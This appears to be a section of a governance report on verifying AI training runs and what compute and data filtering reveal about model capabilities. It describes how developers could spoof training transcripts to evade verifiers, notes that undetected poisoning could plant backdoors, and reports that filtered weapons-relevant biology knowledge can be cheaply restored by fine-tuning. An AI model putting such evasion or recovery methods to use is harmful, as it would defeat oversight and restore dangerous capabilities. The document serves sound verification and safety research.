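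Since rounding differences prevent an exact match, the verifier accepts any re-run that ends within a tolerance of the saved checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the scheme with little compute. A forger can choose starting weights close to the stolen model's weights, or design and reorder the data so that each update moves the weights toward them. A forger can also join checkpoints from two runs, or invent intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a full repair may require a better understanding of optimization.

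Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The suspect is now the developer, who has the real checkpoints and may spend more computation on a spoof than the original run took. Suppose the developer trained on data *D\** and got the weights *W\**. A valid protocol must meet two conditions:

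- If the developer reports *D\** truthfully, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − *δ*₁.
- If the developer reports other data *D*, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − *δ*₂, whatever computationally feasible method the developer used to construct the false transcript.

Both *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues don't prove that their method satisfies this definition, and they describe it as a toolkit of heuristics. They note that a verifier who does much less work than the original run will almost certainly miss a *D* that differs from *D\** in only a few documents. In practice, they aim to catch developers who misreport a substantial fraction of the data.

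### The verification procedure

**Fixing the starting weights and data order.** Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the results into a seed:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₐ*), *r*),

where H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the documents, and *r* is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn *s* into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the documents. The developer leaves the last documents in this order out of training, so that the verifier can use them for comparison.

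This rule makes uniqueness plausible. A forger can no longer pick convenient starting weights. To design a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the forger would have to know what the weights will be when training reaches that document. But those weights depend on the order of the data, which depends on the seed, which depends on the document, so changing even one character reshuffles the data. For the same reason, the forger can't swap one batch for another that gives nearly the same update, as in the forged records discussed under artifact claims.

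The argument doesn't hold for very simple models, which can reach the same final weights from any starting point, so a random start gives no protection. Choi and colleagues argue informally that large networks are different because their hidden units can appear in any order. Such a network therefore has an enormous number of equivalent final states, and a random start is very unlikely to lead to the one the forger wants. They leave open exactly when this holds. The rule also doesn't cover documents that would push the weights the same way at any point in training, though nobody is known to have constructed any.

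The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, as developers of large models already do. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. After the run, the verifier receives the transcript, recomputes the seed from the data, and checks that the first checkpoint contains the right starting weights.

**Testing every segment cheaply.** Re-running the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier first looks for suspicious segments. The main test uses the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. For a document *d* and checkpoint *W*,

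memorization = average loss on the held-out documents − loss on *d*.

In a genuine run, this number jumps at the checkpoint right after the segment containing *d* and then gradually declines, whereas an invented checkpoint lacks the jump.

The verifier can use these jumps to test the declared data order. It finds the median jump among documents from the whole run, then samples 100 documents from the segment in question. If the declared order is false, about half of the sampled documents should have jumps above the median, and 70 or more would do so by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

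The jumps can also reveal that the developer skipped data. Suppose the verifier finds the level that 10% of held-out documents fall below. If the developer trained on the whole segment, perhaps 1% of its documents fall below that level. If the developer skipped half of its documents, the figure rises to about 5.5%, because the skipped documents behave like held-out ones. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 55%, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

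The verifier also checks that the loss on held-out text changes smoothly and that the weights move about as far in each segment as in neighboring ones. A transcript glued together from two separate runs tends to fail the last check, because the weights of separate runs are usually far apart.

**Re-running selected segments.** The verifier re-runs the segments that failed a cheap test and some that it picks at random. If the segment started at *A*, the developer reported reaching *B*, and the re-run reached *B′*, the reproduction error is

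distance(*B′*, *B*) / average of distance(*A*, *B′*) and distance(*A*, *B*).

If the weights moved 10 units during the segment and the re-run ended 0.1 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 1%. Dividing by the distance moved makes segments comparable, since the weights change much faster in some parts of training than in others. The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating honestly trained segments and measuring how much the results vary.

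### The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving 18 checkpoints. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, had published the exact order of their training data.

The memorization pattern appeared in all of these models, though it was weak near the end of training in the smallest Pythia model. It was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for use on M.

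The researchers then simulated several spoofs:

- **Gluing.** They switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights made an abrupt jump, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data declared before the switch.
- **Averaging.** They replaced later checkpoints with averages of two real ones. They could make the loss on held-out text look normal, but the memorization pattern disappeared.
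- **Omission.** They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment. Using 1% of the training data, the test consistently separated honest segments from those with omissions, including the 5% omissions, the smallest they tried. The test gave a poor estimate for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but worked well for the larger models.
- **Addition.** They trained GPT-2 on undeclared data in one segment, adding either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of code. The memorization test missed both, because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. Re-running the segment revealed them. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, re-running also revealed an addition of one thirty-second, or about 3%.

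The tests that don't re-run segments can take as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% as many documents as the segment contains, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same document. That gives 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. In the GPT-2 experiment, re-running just one of the 18 segments would have added 5.6%.

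A more serious limitation for current models is that the procedure requires a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data as it trains. Choi and colleagues suggest using a new seed for each batch when data arrives in large batches, but their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning. A verified transcript of M's pre-training would therefore provide little evidence about the later stages of training that increasingly determine what models can do.

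### How many segments to re-run

Suppose M's developer saved 6,000 checkpoints, so that each segment covers 2.5 billion tokens. The weights alone would take up 840 terabytes, and the developer would also have to store the optimizer's internal values so that the verifier can restart training. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *n* random ones, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

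1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. If only 0.5% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 600 re-runs.

Re-running 60 segments, or 1% of M's run, would take the original cluster about 11 hours. Re-running 600 would take four and a half days and would still have only a 10% chance of finding a single false segment among the 6,000. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which is true only if the false data changes the weights by more than the tolerance.

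Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of undeclared data added to a few segments. A developer that spreads undeclared data over the whole run will probably fail a random check. One that adds a lot of data to a few segments may cause a visible jump in the weights, though it could hide the jump by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. The method can't rule out copyright violations or backdoors, and even a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor.

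A 26% chance of detection may still be useful if the penalty is high. It might deter a company that could lose its license, though a government that considers the hidden training vital to its security might still take the risk.

### Limiting the compute available for a spoof

Baker and colleagues make the verifier's task easier by combining transcripts with compute accounting. If the accounting rules out large undeclared jobs, and none of the declared jobs was secretly used to build a forgery, a cheating developer must fit both the real training and the forgery into the compute that the declared run would have used. This brings the problem closer to proof-of-learning, in which only forgeries that take little compute matter.

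In the earlier accounting example, a verifier that accepted 40% utilization left 900,000 chip-hours free for a developer that reached 50%. If that developer skipped the declared run and trained a different model of the same size, it would have only those hours to produce a spoof, about a quarter of what the declared run would take. A smaller secret run would leave more hours for the spoof.

The two checks depend on each other, since the accounting in turn assumes that the declared jobs really happened. A developer could pad its code with useless instructions or declare the same job twice. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate jobs, but they expect padding to be harder to catch.

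Code can also make a spoof look faithful. A supposed training program could read finished weights hidden in the data and copy them into the model. Every re-run would then reproduce the declared checkpoints perfectly. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only programs of the form

new weights = old weights + *u*(current and past gradients),

where *u* is a simple rule, perhaps under 10,000 characters long. That is far too short to contain the weights of a large model.

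They list further constraints, such as requiring the developer to reproduce intermediate calculations as well as checkpoints, or to include a number from the verifier in the run so that the developer can't prepare the results in advance. They say it's unclear which combination would rule out every spoof and call for more attempts to break the methods. This seems like the right priority, since the evidence for uniqueness is largely that known attacks fail.

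### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation is correct without revealing the private data it uses. The developer commits to the data and starting weights, expresses each training step as exact arithmetic, and generates a proof that every result follows from the previous ones. The verifier can check the proof quickly without re-running the training.

*zkDL* (2023) presented an early system of this kind for neural network training. Generating the proofs is still very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews VeriLoRA, a system that proves training steps for adapters on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes about two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to all of M's training, the original cluster would need more than 120 years to generate the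 proofs.

The verifier has to trust the cryptography and accept an approximation. Chips train models with floating-point numbers and round the result of each operation, while existing proof systems use exact arithmetic on a simplified version of the calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore guarantees correct training only within stated tolerances, though its proof would still fail if the training run skipped an update or used a forbidden document.

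A valid proof also doesn't show that the inputs were the right ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about verified computation in general. M's developer could commit to an already trained model as its "starting weights" and still generate a valid proof of the steps that follow. The verifier therefore needs a rule for the starting weights here too.

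*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it.

Some systems with similar names prove a different kind of claim. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to its weights, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves that the weights reach a stated loss on it. Proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This takes much less computation than proving every training step, but the proof doesn't cover those steps, so it supports a property claim about the weights without showing which run produced them.

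*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that needs less computation. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results while monitoring devices recorded the traffic between machines. The verifier would later pick random steps, and the developer would re-run them and prove that sampled calculations match both the hashes and the recorded traffic. The proofs would check the floating-point operations the chips performed without revealing the model's architecture.

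They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design leaves out reinforcement learning, mixtures of experts and runs that span several data centers, so it wouldn't cover many current models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes re-running random samples the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs a later option if they mature, which seems sensible given these costs.

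### Trusted hardware and exact replay

If all of M's training took place in trusted hardware, the chips' certificates could link the run to the final weights directly. The verifier would have to trust the manufacturer and assume that the developer, which physically controls the chips, can't break their protection. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's trusted-hardware technologies in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

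Exact replay needs no tolerance because the re-run matches the original bit for bit. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the training and compares results with the developer. If the results differ, a binary search finds the first step where they diverged, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. But the auditor still has to repeat the training, and both sides must control how their chips round numbers.

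Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making a 7-billion-parameter model train identically each time on eight identical H100s added 1.6–8.2% overhead. The overhead can be higher when many chips share each layer's calculations. Available methods for making communication between the chips repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%.

### Protocols from 2026

Three protocols from 2026 use random re-runs but differ in what they record and whom the verifier must trust.

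*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update. The fingerprint is a projection of the weights onto fixed random directions, so changing even a few weights almost always changes it. The system replays about 1% of updates. When changes to the data were spread evenly over the run, it detected added, omitted and substituted data with near certainty at the rates known to be effective for poisoning. The verifier can also check the final weights against the record.

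Recording every update helps detect undeclared data concentrated in one part of the run. Suppose M trained on 4 million tokens per update, and the developer hid 100 million undeclared tokens in 25 consecutive updates. Re-running 60 of the 6,000 segments would have about a 1% chance of including the segment with the hidden tokens. Re-running 1% of individual updates would include at least one of the 25 about 22% of the time, for a similar amount of computation.

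However, the fast version relies on obfuscated software that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this software without the verifier noticing. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but it is a strong assumption when the developer is a government with skilled engineers.

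*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a cloud company to train an existing model further. A committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals of the training and compares the gradients at the end of each interval rather than the weights, because later steps such as clipping can hide a deviation in the weights. The researchers measured how much gradients vary between honest runs on ten types of chip. They then tested an attacker who knew the rule and tried to change particular answers without exceeding the limit on gradient differences. OVIG withstood every attack they tried, while proof-of-learning and a test based on memorization each failed in at least one setting.

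OVIG assumes that most committee members are honest, that somebody measured the normal variation honestly, and that the cloud company can't predict which intervals the committee will check. It also relies on the threat of the company losing a deposit if it cheats, which would probably not deter a state.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the customer never sees the model. The provider divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, and commits to the values at the edges of each block. Trusted hardware at the provider's site later recomputes the blocks that the customer selects. Because each block is small, the full model doesn't have to fit in protected memory. Jin and colleagues see that requirement as the main obstacle to running all of the training on trusted hardware. The customer still has to trust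 the hardware.

| Method | Main assumption | Largest model in tests | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript tests (Choi and colleagues) | No workable new attack | 1 billion parameters | 1.3%, plus re-runs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step (VeriLoRA) | Sound cryptography and an acceptable approximation | 13 billion, adapters only | About 1,000 times the step |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Reliable traffic monitors | Not yet built | 2–10%, estimated at 405 billion |
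| All training in trusted hardware | Honest manufacturer and secure chips | Impractical for large models, according to Jin and colleagues | Not applicable |
| Exact replay | Both sides control rounding | 7 billion, on identical chips | 1.6–8.2%, plus the replay |
| *Training Witnesses* | The developer can't tamper with the signing software | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| *OVIG* | Honest committee majority and calibration | 4 billion, further training only | 14.3%, without calibration |
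| Block checks (Jin and colleagues) | Secure trusted hardware | Several open models, fine-tuning only | Low, by their own description |

None of these tests covered a full pre-training run close to M's size. The percentages also differ in whether they measure the developer's overhead or the verifier's.

*OVIG* and the block checks address an easier problem than verifying M's pre-training. They start from a known base model, and the customer specifies the data, so the provider has little freedom to invent a different history. M's developer chose its own data and may have done earlier runs that nobody else knows about.

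### Bridging assumptions

Suppose M's transcript passes every test. To conclude that the declared run produced M's weights, the verifier still has to assume the following:

1. The developer committed to the transcript before it could learn which segments the verifier would re-run.
2. The starting weights came from the agreed seed, with no earlier training hidden in them.
3. The developer couldn't construct another convincing transcript for the same weights with the compute available to it.
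4. The training program performs real updates and doesn't copy in weights prepared elsewhere.
5. The tolerance is wide enough for honest rounding differences but too narrow for a meaningful change in the data.
6. Any false segments were numerous enough for random checks to find, or unusual enough to fail the cheap tests.
7. The transcript covers every stage that the claim covers, including any reinforcement learning.
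8. The equipment, software and people that carried out the checks were trustworthy.
9. There was no further training after the last checkpoint. The verifier can check that this checkpoint has fingerprint *h*, but must also confirm that the deployed service uses the same weights without an undeclared adapter. Otherwise, a perfect transcript of the original run could describe a model that customers no longer use.

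## From the training run to capabilities: compute and data as evidence of what a model can do

A verifier who has confirmed that the declared run produced M's weights knows how much compute went into M and what its developer left out of the data. Regulators use compute to decide which models need attention, and developers cite filtered data as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both infer a property of the model from facts about the process.

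### Two inferences from compute

A large compute figure supports the conclusion that a model is probably capable, and a small one is often taken to support the conclusion that a model isn't dangerous. The first inference assumes only that the developer used competent methods and reasonable data, which is likely when a run costs millions of dollars. The conclusion is only probable because the run could still have been botched.

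The inference from a small training run to safety needs much stronger premises because, like any claim that a model cannot do something, it covers methods nobody has tried yet. It assumes that such a run can't produce a dangerous model even with better algorithms, help from a stronger model, further training, or more computation when the model is used.

It also assumes that a dangerous model must be large and general-purpose. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of M's compute. They warn that someone could misuse specialized biological models to help design hazardous pathogens.

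Limits on training rely on inferring from how a model was trained whether it is safe. MIRI is a research institute that warns against building powerful AI under current conditions. In its *Summary* of verification mechanisms, it calls training compute "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" because the most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale. That is a good reason to watch large training runs, but it doesn't show that small ones are harmless.

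### From compute to loss

The case for using compute starts from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the size of its training run. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who built Chinchilla published this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. For M, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

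1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 ≈ 1.86.

Chinchilla had the same number of parameters but less than a tenth of the data, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94.

A developer could also have used M's compute to train a model with 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives that model the same loss of 1.86. This is why a regulator can often use compute alone, without asking how the developer divided it between parameters and data. But the formula's constants depend on the text and methods DeepMind used at the time, so 1.86 is an illustration of the formula, not a forecast that a verifier should hold M to.

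### From loss to particular abilities

The formula doesn't show what M can do that Chinchilla couldn't. Shavit, whose monitoring scheme could enforce compute limits, warned in 2023 that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict how well a model would do particular tasks. He therefore left the choice of a compute threshold to future research.

Capabilities are harder to predict from compute when tasks are all-or-nothing, as many are. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of these, performance improved again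 with further scaling.

Researchers have since found smoother measures. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) scores models by the probability they give to the text of the correct answer, because the share of correct answers can stay near chance in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026) had the same problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where the smaller models were too weak for exam questions to be informative. A smoother score makes it easier to see progress on an existing exam before accuracy rises, but it is less helpful for a dangerous ability that nobody has written a test for.

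Even a perfect forecast of loss would not fully determine what a model can do. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, and the two inferences from compute differ in the same way.

### Getting more from the same compute

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that this requirement had been halving about every eight months for language models, which means that efficiency nearly tripled each year. If efficiency triples yearly, a run of M's size two years from now will match a run of

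6.3 × 10²⁴ × 3² ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

with today's methods. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the answer could be anywhere from about 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶.

To keep covering models of the same capability, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Heim and Koessler point out that the lower limit would apply to more startups and academics, while a fixed limit would exempt increasingly capable models. They also argue that the limit might not need to fall as fast as efficiency rises, because society may get better at managing models of a given capability.

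Distillation can save even more compute. The student model described under process claims took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, including the generation of its training text, which is 55 times less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways developers could achieve comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold. The saving depends on the teacher, the student and the task, so there is no single conversion rate.

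Reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training also add capability. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. For M, that would be equivalent to a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They still recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They also doubted that post-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling.

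That position was reasonable in 2024, but Kaplan and Ivanov have since reported large gains in capability at similar perplexity. The estimate of 5 to 20 times may therefore be too low for models trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) includes results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance kept improving as compute increased 10,000-fold. M performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Ten thousand times as many would take one H100 about an hour at 40% utilization, and somewhat longer in practice because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. The extra compute is less than a millionth of that used to train M.

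According to the same article, this probably has limits. A model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute, since getting past each plateau takes research. The article also explains that including this compute in a threshold would be awkward, because whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how people used it, which the developer may not know when training ends.

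### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". They must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider can try to rebut this with evidence about the particular model. In Toulmin's terms, the presumption is a warrant that allows for exceptions.

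The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, so the Act doesn't presume that such models are safe. But no automatic trigger brings these models to the Commission's attention, so someone has to notice them first.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on what counts as training compute. M's training run used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler quote a recital to the Act that includes synthetic data generation in the total. If another model wrote a third of M's training text, as in the earlier example, generating that text took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including it would bring M's total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

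California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An American executive order from 2023 used the same number, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 53's definition doesn't mention capabilities, so it covers a large model even if the developer shows that it is harmless, and it doesn't cover a dangerous model below the threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, then in about two and a half years a run of M's size would match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves with today's methods.

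Fixed thresholds also cover more models over time. When *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) appeared, no known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 would pass 10²⁶.

This is a particular problem for the EU presumption, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and well over a hundred models can't all be among the most advanced. Heim and Koessler read the definition as a reason to raise the threshold as the leading models grow, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

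The Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds in response to developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute more capable.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. A developer using a given method also can't cut compute without losing capability, whereas the developer might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without making the product much worse. In their scheme, a model above the threshold goes through capability tests, and the results determine most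 of the safety measures it needs.

They concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and every step loses information. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore also recommends using compute only as an initial filter, not to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable.

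*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of these thresholds, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her objection does not rule out thresholds that adjust, and she has proposed combining compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regular updates and additional measures, so their remaining disagreement with Hooker is mostly about whether compute is good enough for the first sorting of models.

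The defense is convincing for models above the threshold, because a false alarm leads to little more than some paperwork and an unnecessary test. It is weaker for models below the threshold, which may never be tested. A filter therefore also relies on the inference from low compute to safety, and mistakes in that inference are hard to discover. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing a sample of smaller models, especially distilled ones and those with heavy reinforcement learning. An outright limit on training relies on the inference even more, since a run that stays below the limit goes ahead without further checks.

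### Leaving dangerous material out of the data

M's developer says it filtered papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training text. Suppose a verifier has confirmed this. M could still have the ability if the filter missed relevant passages, if M can work out the missing facts from what remains, or if somebody supplies them later.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence on how much filtering achieves. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Each run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, 200 times less than M's. The architecture, settings and number of tokens were the same for every model, so differences between the models should come from the data.

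Their strong filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In a weaker version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a general exam, and WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Questions in all three tests in the table have four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

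| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

The strong filter reduced the model's performance to chance on the version of the exam that scores each answer separately, where the model never sees the choices side by side. The same model still scored 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, though some of that margin may reflect skill at guessing rather than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original exam. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may remain. A verifier who used only one version of the exam could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the knowledge was gone.

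Filtering had a smaller effect in a company's own training pipeline. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what remained. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance was again 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the models' above-chance accuracy.

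Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect. Their most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than those trained without filtering. The synthetic documents may have been too unlike real web pages. A verifier should therefore ask for the results of training with the filter as well as its accuracy on labeled examples.

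#### What a document filter misses

Models can learn from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers had selected English documents, but the model still picked up some French because some of those documents quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford therefore tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents.

One study used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. Removing individual tokens increased that gap to more than 7,000 times. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on subjects far from medicine. Token filtering slightly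 reduced their knowledge of biology, the closest subject.

The effect of filtering grew with model size, both in these experiments and in those of Maiwald and colleagues on proteins. That is encouraging for M, which is far larger, but M's dataset is larger too, so a filter with the same small error rate would miss more text. Suppose 0.01% of M's unfiltered text, or 1.5 billion tokens, concerned dangerous pathogens. The term list of O'Brien and colleagues caught about 98% of relevant documents in tests. At that rate, M would still train on about 30 million tokens of pathogen text. A stricter filter would miss less but also remove more harmless biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at this scale as the critical difficulty.

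Removing data about a subject also doesn't always reduce performance on it. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested how well it predicted the effects of mutations. Performance fell substantially for retroviruses but hardly at all for the family that includes influenza, although the process claim, that the data had been removed, was equally true for both. On a related test, performance tended to fall most for the viruses that the unfiltered model had learned best, so there may have been little influenza knowledge to remove.

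#### Supplying the missing information

A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, which summarizes the work, the filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

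This matters whenever a model has a search tool or a customer can paste a paper into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That is fair for a simple question about an abstract, but less reassuring if a novice needs help understanding a difficult paper or combining several. These questions didn't test either kind of help.

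Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on the missing material. Three experiments measured how well filtering holds up:

| Experiment | Filtered model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biology | 305 million tokens | Still below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters, medicine | 0.1 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers |
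| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | About $47–79 of chip time | Recovered the unfiltered model's performance on viral proteins |

These results need not conflict, because they measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and a model can improve at that partly by learning how such papers are written. Answering exam questions requires more specific knowledge. Their result therefore doesn't show that 0.1 million tokens restore a model's medical skill.

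Maiwald and colleagues describe the filter of O'Brien and colleagues as reversible for less than $100. They calculate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs cost about $50. But the filtered model was still worse than the unfiltered one after those runs, so the $50 paid for only a partial recovery. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount" and that continuing would cost little.

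They expect good data to be harder to get than chips, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. How hard the data is to get depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues used protein sequences from a public database, and if M's developer found the pathogen papers on the open web, an attacker probably can too.

Developers can make filtered knowledge harder to recover. Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi regularly updated the model during pre-training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed 2.1 million tokens to match the loss of an unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added a safeguard after training that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous biology. It stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses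 withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together.

#### What a verifier can conclude

A filtering record could also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that stores each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete after training. With four parts, one run yields 16 possible versions. Deletion worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training record for such a model would show that it was trained on virology, even if the developer had deleted that knowledge from the version customers use. The verifier would have to know which version the developer deployed.

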